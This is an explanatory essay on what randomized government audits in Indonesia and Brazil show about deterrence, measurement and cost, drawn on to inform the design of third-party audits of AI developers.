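# Lessons from randomized public audits for designing third-party AI audits

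## How audits deter, and how their effects are measured

In an audit, one party examines another's records, conduct or products against a stated standard so that someone else can rely on the result. Governments audit their own agencies and local authorities, accountants audit company accounts, and environmental auditors measure factory emissions. Since the early 2000s, economists have measured the effects of audits on corruption, waste and pollution, often in programmes where a lottery decided whom the auditors visited or which auditor went. Their results are useful for the newer practice of outside audits of artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the companies that build them.

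National audit offices share a standard, INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), which describes an audit as a systematic and objective search for evidence on whether information, or actual conditions, meet established criteria. The auditor examines the subject, the auditee (the standard's term is "responsible party") answers for it, and the intended users, who may be a parliament, a board or the general public, read the report and act on it. Private accountants work with the same three roles. According to *The five elements*, a guide from ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, an engagement meets the profession's framework only if at least one intended user is someone other than the responsible party. Even a thorough check falls outside the framework if a company orders it only for its own use.

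An auditor may test figures the auditee has produced, as with financial statements, or take the measurements directly. INTOSAI warns that neither kind of audit gives absolute assurance.

Audits also differ in how independent the auditor is of the auditee. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) follow a conventional division into three types: a first-party audit is a company's check of its own products, a second-party audit is a check by or for a contractual partner, and a third-party audit is a check by an ostensibly independent outsider. They argue that a third-party audit may be hard to tell from a first-party one if the auditee picks the auditor, pays the bill and decides what the auditor may see.

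An AI audit may examine a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside auditors with access to non-public information to verify such a company's safety and security claims and to judge its systems, security and decision-making against standards. An audit of a deployed system can be much narrower, such as checking whether an advertising platform breaks housing discrimination law. There is little controlled evidence on whether AI audits change conduct, but such evidence exists for audits of roads, local governments and factories.

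### The deterrence condition

The economic account of why audits change behaviour goes back to Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. A person offends, on this account, if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Offenders need not have unusual motives, only different costs and benefits. Becker worked with a single probability, the chance of conviction. With audits it helps to split that probability into three. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, wrongdoing pays when

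G > p × d × s × F

G is the gain from wrongdoing. The audit probability, p, is the chance that an auditor examines the auditee; d is the chance that an audit finds the wrongdoing; s is the chance that a finding leads to a sanction; and F is the size of the sanction, in the same units as G. The right-hand side is the expected sanction.

With invented values of 0.5 for d and 0.2 for s, an audit probability p of 0.04 gives an expected sanction of 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.004, or 0.4% of F. If an audit is certain (p = 1), the expected sanction is 10% of F. Deterrence rises 25-fold, in proportion to the number of audits, but anyone who gains more than 10% of F from misconduct still profits on average. If prosecutors act on 80% of findings instead of 20%, the expected sanction rises from 10% to 40% of F when audits are certain, but only from 0.4% to 1.6% when p is 0.04. Because the terms multiply,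 increasing one adds more deterrence when the others are high, and none if any of the others is zero.

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, raised the probability of an audit from 4% to 100% for village road projects in Indonesia. Almost 20% of spending remained unaccounted for even when an audit was certain, perhaps because most findings were procedural and prosecutions were rare.

The chance of being audited depends on the period over which it is measured. Brazil's federal audit agency chooses municipalities by public lottery, and *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) puts the average chance at 1.3% per lottery. With four lotteries a year, the annual chance is 1 − (1 − 0.013)⁴, or about 5%. Over a mayor's four-year term, the chance ranged from 8.6% in the state of Minas Gerais to 26.4% in Rio de Janeiro. Auditors also review several years of past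 spending, so money that a mayor misuses in one year can still be audited after a later lottery.

Deterrence, though, depends on how likely the auditee thinks an audit is. Brazilian mayors could work out their chance of being selected in any one lottery, but they could not know how many lotteries were coming, because changes in the federal budget made the number vary between one and seven a year.

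The best evidence that the other terms matter alongside p comes from the same country. For *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, Zamboni and Litschig (2018) worked with the agency to raise the annual audit probability from about 5% to about 25% in 120 municipalities. The higher risk applied to all local government activities, but only one of the three they studied changed in response.

| Activity | Sanction without an audit | What an audit can establish | Worst legal sanction | Response to higher audit risk |
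|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public purchasing | Unlikely, since officials can hide what they do | A paper trail that is usable in court | Job loss, fines, prison | Corruption fell |
| Health services | Unlikely | Patients' complaints, which staff can dispute | Job loss | No detectable change, though service was often poor |
| Cash transfers to families | Likely, since neighbours and programme staff can observe income and children | Little that is new | Loss of the benefit | No detectable change; breaches were already rare |

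This pattern is consistent with the condition but does not prove it. Zamboni and Litschig varied only p and had no data on the sanctions that followed, so they argue for the other terms from law and circumstance. Purchasing and primary care also differ in many other ways that might explain the pattern. Zamboni and Litschig do cite two Indian programmes that recorded health workers' attendance directly. Absence fell in both, though in one only until administrators undermined the scheme. One would expect these results if weak proof was the problem in Brazil's clinics.

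As the cash-transfer row shows, the simple condition omits the probability q that neighbours or managers would expose and punish the wrong anyway. Extra audits add to the expected sanction only in the remaining 1 − q of cases. Where q is high, there is also less wrongdoing left to deter.

Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, so that only the product of probability and penalty counts, the cheapest policy pushes the probability towards zero and raises the penalty to match, because catching people costs money. He also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is harsh, in which case a higher F lowers s. People with judicial experience commonly hold that likelihood deters more than severity. In this framework, that implies offenders enjoy risk, since severity would deter more if they disliked it. The law also often caps the penalty. A Brazilian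 health worker who stays away from the clinic can lose the job and nothing more, so any extra deterrence has to come from p, d or s.

### Other routes

Audit findings can reach voters or customers as well as courts and regulators. The prospect of losing votes or sales deters much as a fine does, so those losses can be counted in F. Exposure can also have an effect where it failed to deter, since voters may remove a mayor whose thefts an audit revealed. The prospect of audits may change who stands for office, and an audit may teach the auditee what the rules require, which would help even if nobody were punished.

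Avis and colleagues tried to compare the importance of these routes. Municipalities that had been audited before had about 8% less corruption than those facing their first audit. The economists fitted a model of mayors and voters to the data and attributed 72% of that reduction to fear of legal consequences. They found less support for electoral pressure, voters replacing bad mayors, and better candidates. The 72% estimate depends on the model being right, but a simpler comparison also supports the legal explanation, since a past audit raised the likelihood of later legal action by 20%.

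Learning the rules seems to have contributed little to the effect of audits in Brazil. Acts of mismanagement, such as badly completed documents or poor storage of food, did not decline after an audit, though these are the errors that learning the rules should reduce first. The evidence also did not support the idea that mayors learned to hide corruption better.

Brundage and colleagues expect customers to play a role for AI companies similar to that of voters, with developers that pass rigorous audits gaining an advantage in bids for contracts. This forecast depends on buyers being able to see and understand the audit results.

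### Two uses of chance

Measuring an audit's effect requires knowing what the auditee would have done without it. Comparing audited places with unaudited ones is usually misleading, because many audit bodies use risk-based selection, meaning they audit places where complaints or odd figures suggest trouble. Audited places can then look worse than unaudited ones even when the audits help.

To isolate an effect, researchers randomly assign people, places or firms to two groups. The treatment group receives whatever is under study, such as a higher audit probability, and the control group does not. If the groups are large enough, random assignment makes them alike on average in everything else, known or unknown, so a later difference too large to be due to chance is the effect of the treatment. In a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control, such as a government lottery or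 the date of an election, sorts people or places into groups much as random assignment would.

Audit agencies use random selection as an enforcement policy because it gives every eligible auditee some chance of being audited and makes it hard to predict who will be on the list or to buy a way off it. Random selection seems to be uncommon. Of the thirteen audit schemes that Raji and colleagues compare, mostly American federal ones, only the checking of certified telecommunications equipment already on the market uses it. The others are voluntary, cover everyone, or select auditees based on risks or complaints. Brazil's audit lottery, which began in 2003, uses the same machinery as a popular national money lottery, and the results are televised.

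Random selection can be used to measure an audit's effect without being used to enforce a rule, and vice versa. In Indonesia, a random draw decided which villages were certain to be audited, but once villagers heard the result, they were no longer uncertain. Brazil's ordinary lottery keeps mayors uncertain about whether they will be audited, and the government created it to fight corruption, not to run an experiment.

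Zamboni and Litschig added a research lottery to the ordinary audit lottery. In May 2009 the agency publicly drew 120 municipalities and wrote to their mayors that it would audit 30 of the 120 a year later. The remaining 5,400 or so municipalities stayed in the ordinary lottery and served as the control group. The extra lottery was necessary because, in the ordinary one, all municipalities in the same state face the same threat of audit until the draw, so there is no control group for measuring the threat's effect.

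The ordinary lottery does offer a natural experiment on the effect of a past audit. Avis and colleagues used it to compare municipalities that the lottery had selected before with those it was selecting for the first time. Their estimate is evidence on whether undergoing an audit reforms an auditee, while the research lottery provides evidence on whether a higher chance of being audited keeps auditees honest before any audit takes place. Someone deciding how often to audit mostly needs the second kind of evidence.

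The effect of audits on wrongdoing is hard to measure because wrongdoing is hidden, and in unaudited places nobody has looked for it. Zamboni and Litschig could compare only municipalities that the agency eventually visited, which were 30 from the treatment group and, in their larger comparisons, 90 from the control group. The agency that threatened the audits therefore also measured the response, though its auditors applied one national standard and earned no bonus for finding irregularities.

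News of an audit can also deter corruption elsewhere. Avis and colleagues found less corruption in municipalities whose neighbours had been audited, if local media were there to report it. When audits deter corruption in the control group as well, comparing the two groups understates the effect. Displacement leads to an overstatement, because officials may shift theft to money that the auditors do not check or delay it until the scrutiny ends. Zamboni and Litschig could not rule out displacement, because they had no audit data on non-federal transfers or on the period after the experiment.

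## Village roads in Indonesia: certain audits against community participation

In the Brazilian research lottery, the same agency threatened mayors with audits and measured their response. In Indonesia, Olken separated these roles. Government auditors made the threat, and engineers he had trained dug into the finished roads to estimate how much money had gone missing. He also tested community monitoring, a popular alternative to audits in which the people who use a service or project check it themselves. The World Bank had just devoted its 2004 *World Development Report* to putting poor people in charge of such checks.

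The roads were part of the Kecamatan (subdistrict) Development Project, a national programme that was funded by a World Bank loan and reached about 15,000 villages a year. A typical village received about $8,800 for infrastructure, more than its ordinary annual budget. An elected team of villagers bought the materials, hired the workers and built the road without contractors. The experiment covered 608 villages in East and Central Java that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel in 2003.

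A dishonest team had two main ways to steal. It could arrange for a supplier to list more rock on the receipt than the trucks delivered, then split the overpayment with the supplier. Javanese villagers also often donate labour to public works, and the team could bill the project for that labour as if it had been paid.

The programme already had some safeguards. The team received its money in three instalments and had to explain its spending to an open village meeting before it could draw the next one. In practice, only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults came, most of them from the village elite. The government's development audit agency, BPKP, also audited about 4% of projects.

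### The audits, the invitations and the comment forms

A random draw made an audit certain in 283 villages and left the other 325 with a 4% chance of one. Olken drew whole subdistricts, so that either all the study villages in a subdistrict faced a certain audit or none did. Officials in neighbouring villages talk to each other, and if the draw had been by village, some might have feared that auditors visiting the subdistrict would visit them too. A separate draw, by village, gave 199 villages invitations to the accountability meetings, 202 invitations with anonymous comment forms, and 207 neither.

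Fieldworkers announced the treatments after the programme had settled each road's design and budget but before anyone bought materials. BPKP later sent each village in the audit group a letter confirming that it would be audited. To show that the threat was real, auditors visited one randomly chosen village in each of the group's subdistricts during construction. They audited all 283 villages in the group once the roads were finished.

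Nobody could be sure beforehand that the audits would reduce theft. BPKP itself had a reputation for corruption, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomized trials. Village officials might have shared the stolen money with the auditors.

BPKP ordinarily sent its audit findings to project officials for follow-up. In the experiment, the auditors also read the findings out at a special village meeting, so some of the effect may be due to publicity rather than to the higher probability of an audit.

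Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting uninvited, and the village head, who issues the invitations, can fill the room with supporters. To counter this, researchers added 300 or 500 invitations before each of the three accountability meetings, enough for about half the households. They also randomized whether schoolchildren took the invitations home or neighbourhood heads handed them out.

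The comment form was attached to the invitation. Villagers could use it to rate the prices paid, the financial management and the quality of construction, and to add remarks. They returned the forms to a sealed box, and a fieldworker read a summary aloud at the meeting.

### How the engineers measured missing expenditures

Missing expenditures are the gap between what a project reports having spent and what independent engineers estimate it cost. A village had to account for every rupiah it received, so stolen money had to appear somewhere in that gap. Estimating the true cost took four steps:

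1. **Quantities.** Engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points on the road. They measured the sand, rock and gravel in each hole and scaled up using the road's length and average width.
2. **Prices.** Surveyors collected three to five prices for each material, including transport to the village, and took the median. They used only sources outside the village, in case the project's own suppliers were colluding with officials.
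3. **Wages.** Workers told interviewers which tasks had been paid and which voluntary, and what a day's work earned. Olken combined their answers with the amount of work in the road and the amount one person can do in a day.
4. **Calibration.** Some material disappears honestly, as when sand blows off a truck. The researchers built four test roads, each 60 metres long, measured every delivery, and then dug them up in the same way. For every cubic metre of gravel the engineers could find, 1.75 had gone in. The ratio was 1.2 for rock and 1.0 for sand, probably because gravel slips through the rocks and ends up in the sand layer.

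The measure itself is a difference of logarithms:

missing expenditures = ln(reported cost) − ln(estimated cost)

If a village reports $8,000 and the engineers estimate $6,300, the result is 0.24, or roughly 24%, which was the average in the study. (The logarithm slightly exaggerates. As a plain share of the reported $8,000, the gap is 21%.)

The average estimate of missing spending depends on the calibration. Treating sand and gravel as one material, for instance, lowers it from 24% to 22%. The comparison between groups of villages is much more reliable, because a wrong allowance for honest losses shifts the estimates for both groups by about the same amount.

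Audit findings would have been a poor substitute for the measurements Olken's engineers took, even if auditors had visited enough ordinary villages to allow a comparison. An auditor who takes a bribe may report nothing, so a fall in findings could mean less theft or more bribery. Auditors also count a missing receipt as a finding, whether or not anyone stole anything. The engineers measured the villages in both groups by the same method and finished before the final audits began. Fieldworkers had not told the villagers that the engineers were coming.

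Asking villagers how corrupt a project was can also be misleading. Villagers perceived more corruption in ethnically diverse villages, but J-PAL reports that Olken's data on missing expenditures do not show more corruption there.

Incompetent builders can also waste materials, so not all missing money is stolen. If audits had worked by putting better builders in charge, the aspects of quality that cost little, such as how well the team compacted the surface, should have improved too. They did not, and adjusting for them left the results unchanged. Olken dropped about 12% of villages because he could not match their accounts to a measurable road, but whether a village was dropped was unrelated to its treatment.

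### Audits reduced theft by about eight points

The table gives average missing expenditures without and with each treatment, and the estimated change in percentage points. The p-value is the probability of estimating a change at least that large if the treatment had no effect.

| Treatment | Main road items | Materials only | Unskilled wages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | 27.7% to 19.2% (−8.5, p = 0.06) | 24.0% to 16.2% (−7.8, p = 0.14) | 31.2% to 23.1% (−7.7, p = 0.48) |
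| Invitations | 25.2% to 23.0% (−2.1, p = 0.56) | 20.9% to 22.1% (+1.4, p = 0.73) | 36.9% to 18.0% (−18.7, p = 0.06) |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2% to 22.8% (−2.2, p = 0.46) | 20.9% to 18.0% (−2.8, p = 0.41) | 36.9% to 26.7% (−9.9, p = 0.26) |

Certain audits reduced the missing money by about 30%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of roughly zero to 17 percentage points. Including smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls gives a slightly larger effect with stronger evidence, a fall from 29.1% to 19.9% (p = 0.03). Olken's least favourable estimate, a 4.8-point drop for the road alone (p = 0.12), comes from comparing villages only within the groups he used for the random draw. The same method gives a 9.0-point drop once the smaller works are included (p = 0.01). His summary figure of eight points is reasonable, though the true effect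 could be half that or nearly double.

The audits reduced overreporting of quantities. Reported prices were close to market prices even in villages that were not guaranteed an audit, presumably because anyone can look up the price of gravel, while checking how much of it is in a road means digging. The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the auditors' visits. Losses were not significantly lower in villages visited during construction than in those still waiting for their first audit when the engineers came.

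### Participation protected wages

The invitations raised average attendance by villagers outside the elite from 16 to 29, but only about 0.7 more people spoke at each meeting. Attendees were slightly more likely to raise a possible case of corruption. The comment forms raised the share of villages taking serious action, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back, by 3.8 points, but such action remained rare. Losses were 18 points lower in villages that took it than in others. Even if the action caused that whole difference, the increase due to the forms would have reduced average losses by only 18 × 0.038, or about 0.7 points.

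Neither form of participation had a detectable effect across all spending. This does not rule out an effect, since the confidence interval for invitations includes a fall of up to nine points.

Invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the calculation, but did not reduce losses on materials, which accounted for about three-quarters of project spending. Unskilled labour made up only 20% of reported road spending, so a 19-point reduction in missing wages lowers total losses by less than four points.

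Villagers might have caught wage theft because it was easier to see or because they cared more about it, and Olken favours the second explanation. Villagers' suspicions matched inflated material prices to some extent but bore almost no relation to missing wages, so they do not seem to have known more about wages. The invitations also had less effect where more of the workers came from outside the village and could not attend its meetings. A worker who discovers that the team has billed for his donated labour can demand the money, but someone who exposes a thin layer of rock gets only a small share of a better road and can leave the job to a neighbour, which economists call free-riding. Olken's evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, since he did not randomly assign where the workers came from.

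How the comment forms reached people seems to have mattered a good deal. Missing expenditures on the road fell by 5 to 9 percentage points when schoolchildren took the forms home, close to the effect of an audit, but did not fall when neighbourhood heads handed them out. The forms from neighbourhood heads also came back with better ratings (0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.39), although more money was missing in those villages. The heads had apparently given them to people who supported the project. The result for schools is one of several subgroup comparisons, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.15, so it deserves less confidence than the audit result. For invitations without forms, the way they were distributed made no clear difference.

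Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a reanalysis also titled *Monitoring Corruption*, used Olken's randomization to test whether audits and participation help or hinder each other. They pooled the two participation treatments and looked at villages where schools had distributed the papers. Participation cut missing expenditures by 8.3 points in villages without a certain audit but had no detectable effect in villages with one. Villagers facing a certain audit also raised fewer problems at meetings in response to the invitations, perhaps because they thought the auditors would handle the problems.

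The evidence for this crowding-out is weak. The difference between the two groups of villages is significant only at the 10% level, and not even at that level under two other methods of calculation. There is also less theft left for villagers to stop once an audit is certain. Still, the reanalysis makes it hard to dismiss participation based on the averages in the table, because almost half of the villages in those averages were expecting an audit.

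### Why 19% was still missing

A certain audit raises only one term of the deterrence condition, and detection and punishment both remained doubtful. BPKP reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages it audited, but these were mostly problems of procedure:

- 50% had a daily expenditure ledger that broke the rules.
- 38% had not followed the procedures for seeking bids from suppliers.
- 28% had too little proof that materials had arrived.
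- 17% had too few receipts for their spending.

A typical finding was that nobody could verify the purchase of 300 sacks of cement because there was no receipt. A missing receipt is suspicious but not enough to convict anyone, and few if any of the cases produced enough evidence to prosecute.

The auditors' ratings agreed to some degree with those Olken's engineers gave on the same checklist, so the auditors were not simply inventing or suppressing problems. A village whose paperwork scored one standard deviation better had 5.5 points less missing, but BPKP's ratings of the physical road did not predict missing money. An inspector can judge the condition of a finished surface without learning how much rock is underneath.

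With prosecution so unlikely, village heads had more to fear from voters. In the 2005 working-paper version, Olken found that audits reduced missing expenditures by about 31 points more in villages that expected an election for village head within two years than in other villages, and by more still where the head had narrowly won the last election. These effects are too large to take literally. The 31-point difference is significant only at the 10% level, and the journal version mentions the election result only briefly. Still, the difference is in the direction one would expect if audits deter more when the sanction is heavier.

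Olken leans towards the view that the audits led officials to replace theft with nepotism, which the auditors did not check, though he does not claim to have proved it. In villages certain to be audited, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of the project head were 14 points more likely. The average household had a 30% chance of having such work. Officials' relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. Project heads worried about the audit might have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard, but then they should also have hired more people with wide social connections, and they did not.

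Missing expenditures would not reflect this change, since paying a nephew the going rate for real work does not add to them. The eight-point fall may therefore overstate the overall drop in corruption. In their review *Corruption in Developing Countries*, Olken and Pande (2012) describe a wider pattern in which anticorruption policies lose some of their effect as officials find other ways to make money.

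### Whether the audits paid for themselves

Olken put the costs and benefits of a certain audit, for an average village, as follows.

| Item | Dollars per village |
|---|---|
| Direct cost of the audit, including auditors' salaries | −335 |
| Economic loss from the extra taxes needed | −134 |
| Villagers' time in meetings | −31 |
| Income that corrupt officials lost | −468 |
| Value of longer-lasting roads | +1,165 |
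| Extra wages for workers | +86 |
| Other project spending | −37 |
| **Net benefit (after rounding)** | **+245** |

Olken counted the money that officials could no longer steal as a cost of the audits. He did so to be conservative, because officials can spend stolen money like any other. Leaving out this cost would almost triple the net benefit.

The largest number in the table depends on a less cautious assumption, that each dollar of stolen materials destroys $3.41 of future benefits. Olken estimated this figure from an earlier evaluation of the programme's roads and its engineers' views on how long thin roads last. If the true figure were below about $2.70, the net benefit would disappear. A simpler comparison that doesn't need this figure also favours the audits, because the $468 reduction in theft exceeds the $335 direct cost of an audit. Both calculations treat the imprecise estimates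 of the audit's effect as exact.

Participation was far cheaper than audits. Invitations cost about $13 per village, plus $27 of villagers' time. In the working paper, Olken estimated that the invitations produced a net loss of $41 per village, or a net gain of $64 if a dollar is worth more to a poor person. Gonzalez and colleagues estimate a gain of $714, but they assume that participation through schools produces all the benefits of an audit and costs nothing except villagers' time. Participation does save money on auditors, but whether its benefits match those of an audit depends on the same small subgroups as before.

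### Between 4% and 100%, and after the first round

Olken suspects that an audit probability of 25% or 50% might achieve most of the benefit, since a study of call-centre workers had found diminishing returns to closer monitoring. Going from 4% to 25% would take about 22% of the additional audits that his treatment required. Costs rise roughly in line with the number of audits, so 25% would be better value if it achieved more than 22% of the reduction in theft. His data cannot show whether it would, because no village in the experiment faced a probability of 25% or 50%.

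The DRG Learning Digest's *Government and Social Auditing* (2021), a newsletter from the US aid agency USAID, compares Olken's eight-point reduction in Indonesia with Zamboni and Litschig's result in Brazil, where a smaller rise in audit risk, to 25%, reduced corruption and mismanagement by 17 points. The newsletter attributes the difference to prosecutions, which followed audits in Brazil but hardly ever in Indonesia. J-PAL's broader review, *Increasing accountability and reducing corruption through government audits*, similarly found that audits work better where governments can enforce penalties. But the sizes of the two effects cannot be compared directly, because the Brazilian figure comes from auditors' findings on local government and the Indonesian one from holes dug in roads. Two countries are also too few to isolate the role of prosecutions.

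The experiment was also short. Most villages that expected an audit had not yet had one when the engineers measured their roads, so the eight-point effect reflects a new threat that officials had little reason to doubt. Olken stopped collecting data too early to learn how village heads would behave on a third or fourth road, after sitting through a public reading about badly kept ledgers and suffering nothing worse. The DRG Learning Digest expects the effect to shrink as officials see how few consequences follow. It could also grow if voters remember what they heard and remove the worst offenders.

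Olken worried that repeated audits could lead to bribery, because officials who meet the same auditors every year have time to learn which of them will take money and how much they want. He suggests that it might be best to rotate auditors often, or to audit less frequently and punish more severely.

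## Brazil's lottery of municipal audits

Brazil's lottery ran long enough for mayors to learn what usually follows an audit, whereas Olken's experiment ended before village officials could. According to Avis and colleagues, the federal audit agency, the Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), held 40 draws between 2003 and February 2015 and carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, covering more than R$22 billion of federal money. The CGU audited 272 of the municipalities at least twice, which made it possible to measure how an audit affects later conduct.

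### From the draw to the report

Before 2003, federal auditors visited municipalities to evaluate national programmes, and one mayor's misconduct was hard to see in a national report. Seabra, a CGU auditor who interviewed colleagues involved in the programme, recounts in *Como a auditoria governamental pode reduzir a corrupção?* (2024) that the head of the newly created CGU wanted local people to take notice. The agency therefore made the selection of municipalities a public event. Brazil's vice-president attended the first draw, in April 2003, and the president attended the second. An auditor from a private firm supervised the procedure.

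CGU selected 26 municipalities in the first lottery and usually 60 in later ones, drawing separately within each state. It excluded state capitals and municipalities above a population limit, which it raised in steps from 20,000 to 500,000. An audited municipality was exempt from the next three lotteries under the early rule and from the next twelve later on. At four lotteries a year, the longer exemption gave a mayor three years without a visit, although later auditors could examine the previous two to four years of federal transfers.

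Within about a week of the draw, 10 to 15 auditors arrived in each selected municipality and stayed for one or two weeks. Headquarters had already picked projects at random and issued an inspection order for each, for example to check the construction of a school or a purchase of medicine. From August 2005, audits of larger municipalities covered only a few randomly chosen sectors. The auditors examined accounts and bids, measured buildings, checked that hospitals had received equipment, and interviewed residents. If they saw signs of corruption in another project, they had to ask headquarters for a new order before looking into it.

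Olken's worry that officials would get to know their auditors applied less here. CGU's auditors earned high federal salaries and worked in teams, and neither they nor the mayors could choose when an audit took place. Colleagues in Brasília reviewed their reports. Zamboni and Litschig knew of no reported case of collusion.

From March 2006, CGU coded each irregularity as mismanagement, moderate corruption or severe corruption. In the town of Chaval, a representative of the mayor withdrew R$1,200 without accounting for it, which the auditors coded as moderate. One case they coded as severe was a school-bus contract that went to a different firm, and for a different sum, than in the original proposal. But they also used "moderate" for a case in Urbano Santos, where one school went a year without the lunches that the municipality had received money to provide. Avis and colleagues therefore merged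 the two corruption classes and counted acts. Their count gives the R$1,200 the same weight as the year of missing lunches, so it is a better measure of how often officials broke the rules than of how much they stole.

The mayor had five working days to comment on a draft. CGU then published the report online and sent it to the town council, the media, federal ministries and prosecutors, among others. Ministries could stop their transfers, voters could turn against the mayor at the next election, and a conviction for corruption carried one to eight years in prison. CGU also began working directly with the federal police in late 2003, and the two had carried out more than 320 joint operations by November 2017. Seabra thinks these operations did more than anything else to convince mayors that an audit could end in arrest.

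Some mayors and associations of municipalities sued to stop the audits or keep the reports offline. Seven cases had reached Brazil's Superior Court of Justice by 2007, and CGU won all of them. When a political party alleged that the selection was biased, the federal court of accounts ran statistical tests on the draws and found no bias. An agency that chooses its targets by judgement would find it harder to answer such an allegation.

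### Selection since 2015

CGU held fewer draws after the first few years, mainly because of the cost. CGU's *Portaria nº 2.008, de 7 de agosto de 2015* (2015) replaced the original rule and allowed selection by public lottery or by a "vulnerability matrix", a set of indicators of where federal money might be at risk. A local news report, *Ribeirão das Neves entra em programa de fiscalização de repasses*, describes a matrix of 12 indicators and lotteries of 45 places per cycle, four of them state capitals. The lottery continued for a while alongside the matrix, and CGU's *Portaria nº 940, de 25 de maio de 2016* (2016) announced another draw.

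Selection now depends mostly on risk and on which policy CGU wants to examine. Under CGU's *Orientação SFC 4 2023* (2023), staff should rank possible subjects by risk, first for a four-year plan and then for each year's plan. In 2023 CGU also piloted CGU Presente, in which its auditors and a federal ministry jointly choose a policy and some municipalities, then evaluate the policy with local managers and the people who use it. CGU treats the lottery as a past programme in its presentation of the pilot.

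Courts can also add to the agency's work. In August 2024, Supreme Court justice Flávio Dino ordered an audit of "Pix amendments", a type of transfer that members of Congress direct to states and municipalities. States and municipalities received R$17.5 billion through individual members' amendments from 2020 to 2024, according to a CGU figure cited in Dino (2025).

CGU's *Relatório de Gestão 2025* reports audits in 374 municipalities that year, about 7% of all municipalities in Brazil. That share is at least as large as in a typical year of the lottery, although it does not show how much of each municipality's spending the auditors examined. A mayor whose town looks low-risk can now reasonably expect not to be audited, which was never true under the lottery. The studies below all concern the lottery.

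### The effect of a past audit

Avis and colleagues compared repeat audits with first audits in the lotteries from July 2006 to March 2013. Six of the 60 audits in the 22nd lottery were repeats, as were 22 of the 60 in the 38th. The economists compared municipalities only within the same state and lottery, where chance had determined which ones had been audited before. They also adjusted for the number of inspection orders, because more orders turn up more irregularities.

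The 8% reduction in corruption after a past audit came from the most corrupt municipalities. About 9% of municipalities facing a first audit had corruption above a level that only 1% of previously audited ones exceeded.

The analysis of legal consequences could cover every eligible municipality because police operations and convictions are recorded everywhere. An audit raised the yearly chance of a police crackdown on political corruption or a mayor's conviction by 0.5 percentage points, from about 3%, or about 30 extra legal actions on a base of 140. The effect was largely confined to municipalities with a judicial district, where the chance rose by 35%.

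Avis and colleagues assume that mayors are unsure of the odds of an audit and learn from experience, which would explain why a past audit makes a later mayor more honest. Mayors who knew the odds exactly would learn nothing about the next draw from an earlier one. In the model, a mayor's initial belief is as firm as if it came from watching 20 terms of office. Suppose a mayor puts the chance of an audit in any term at 10%, or 2 audits in 20 terms. An audit raises this to 3 in 21, or about 14%, while a term without one lowers it to 2 in 21, or about 9.5%. Where there is local media, the mayor also counts audits in neighbouring municipalities.

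Mayors might instead learn how damaging an audit is to them. The economists also fitted a version of the model that assumes this, but they could not tell from the data which version was right.

The model allows audits to deter through the courts and through voters. For the courts, the estimates are:

chance of legal action in a term = (0.0245 + 0.0052 × a) × r

Here a is 1 if there is an audit and 0 if not, and r is the mayor's level of corruption, measured as the logarithm of the number of corrupt acts. At the average r of 3.98, the chance is 9.8% without an audit and 11.8% with one. An audit also raises the chance that voters observe the corruption from about 1.5% to about 10%.

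To separate the two effects, Avis and colleagues set the 0.0052 to zero, so that audits no longer led to legal action, and calculated how much more corrupt mayors would have been. They did the same for voters. Fear of legal action reduced corruption by 13.8% and fear of voters by 5.3%, while voters' removal of corrupt mayors contributed less than 0.1%. Fear of legal action therefore accounted for 72% of the total reduction of about 19%. These figures cover the whole programme's effect on all mayors, whereas the 8% gap is only the difference between municipalities with and without a past audit. The legal estimate can also include other consequences unrelated to votes, such as a damaged reputation.

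This division is much less certain than the 8%. In their 2016 draft, Avis and colleagues attributed 94% of the reduction to non-electoral costs. The legal effect also looks large relative to the added risk of legal action. If the chance of an audit is 10% and an audit adds 2 percentage points to the chance of legal action, the programme adds only about 0.2 percentage points to an average mayor's risk over a term. For such a small increase to reduce corruption by 14% requires strong assumptions about how mayors respond.

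A simpler test gives the legal explanation some support. Second-term mayors cannot run for re-election, so fear of losing the next election should not restrain them. Yet past audits did not have a detectably smaller effect on them than on first-term mayors. However, the estimates are imprecise, and some second-term mayors go on to seek higher office.

### The effect of expecting an audit

Zamboni and Litschig's experiment measured the response to the threat of an audit by raising the annual audit risk from about 5% to about 25% in 120 municipalities. CGU excluded these municipalities from the ordinary lotteries until a special draw a year later, so their mayors knew when they might be audited but not whether they would be.

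The table below shows the main results. The middle column gives the level of each problem under the ordinary risk, and the last column gives the change in percentage points under the higher risk.

| Outcome | At about 5% risk | Change at about 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share of audited money involved in corrupt purchasing | 18% | −10 |
| Purchases with evidence of corruption | 32% | −15 |
| Purchases with restricted competition that showed corruption | 37% | −19 |
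| Open auctions that showed corruption | 20% | No clear change |
| Households that a health worker visited less than once a month | 50% | No clear change |
| Families receiving the wrong cash transfer for their income | 14% | No clear change |

The 95% confidence interval for the fall in corrupt purchases runs from 5 to 25 points. For the health visits it runs from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 21, so a sizeable improvement could have gone undetected. The interval for cash transfers is narrower, from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 7, so an effect as large as the one on purchasing is unlikely.

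Most of the fall in corruption came from purchases in which officials could limit who competed, such as by choosing whom to invite to bid. Splitting a large purchase into small ones to avoid an open auction counted as corruption, even if nobody stole anything. Officials facing the higher risk made fewer and larger purchases, so part of the fall reflects better procedure. When Zamboni and Litschig excluded splitting, corruption still fell by 8 to 10 points.

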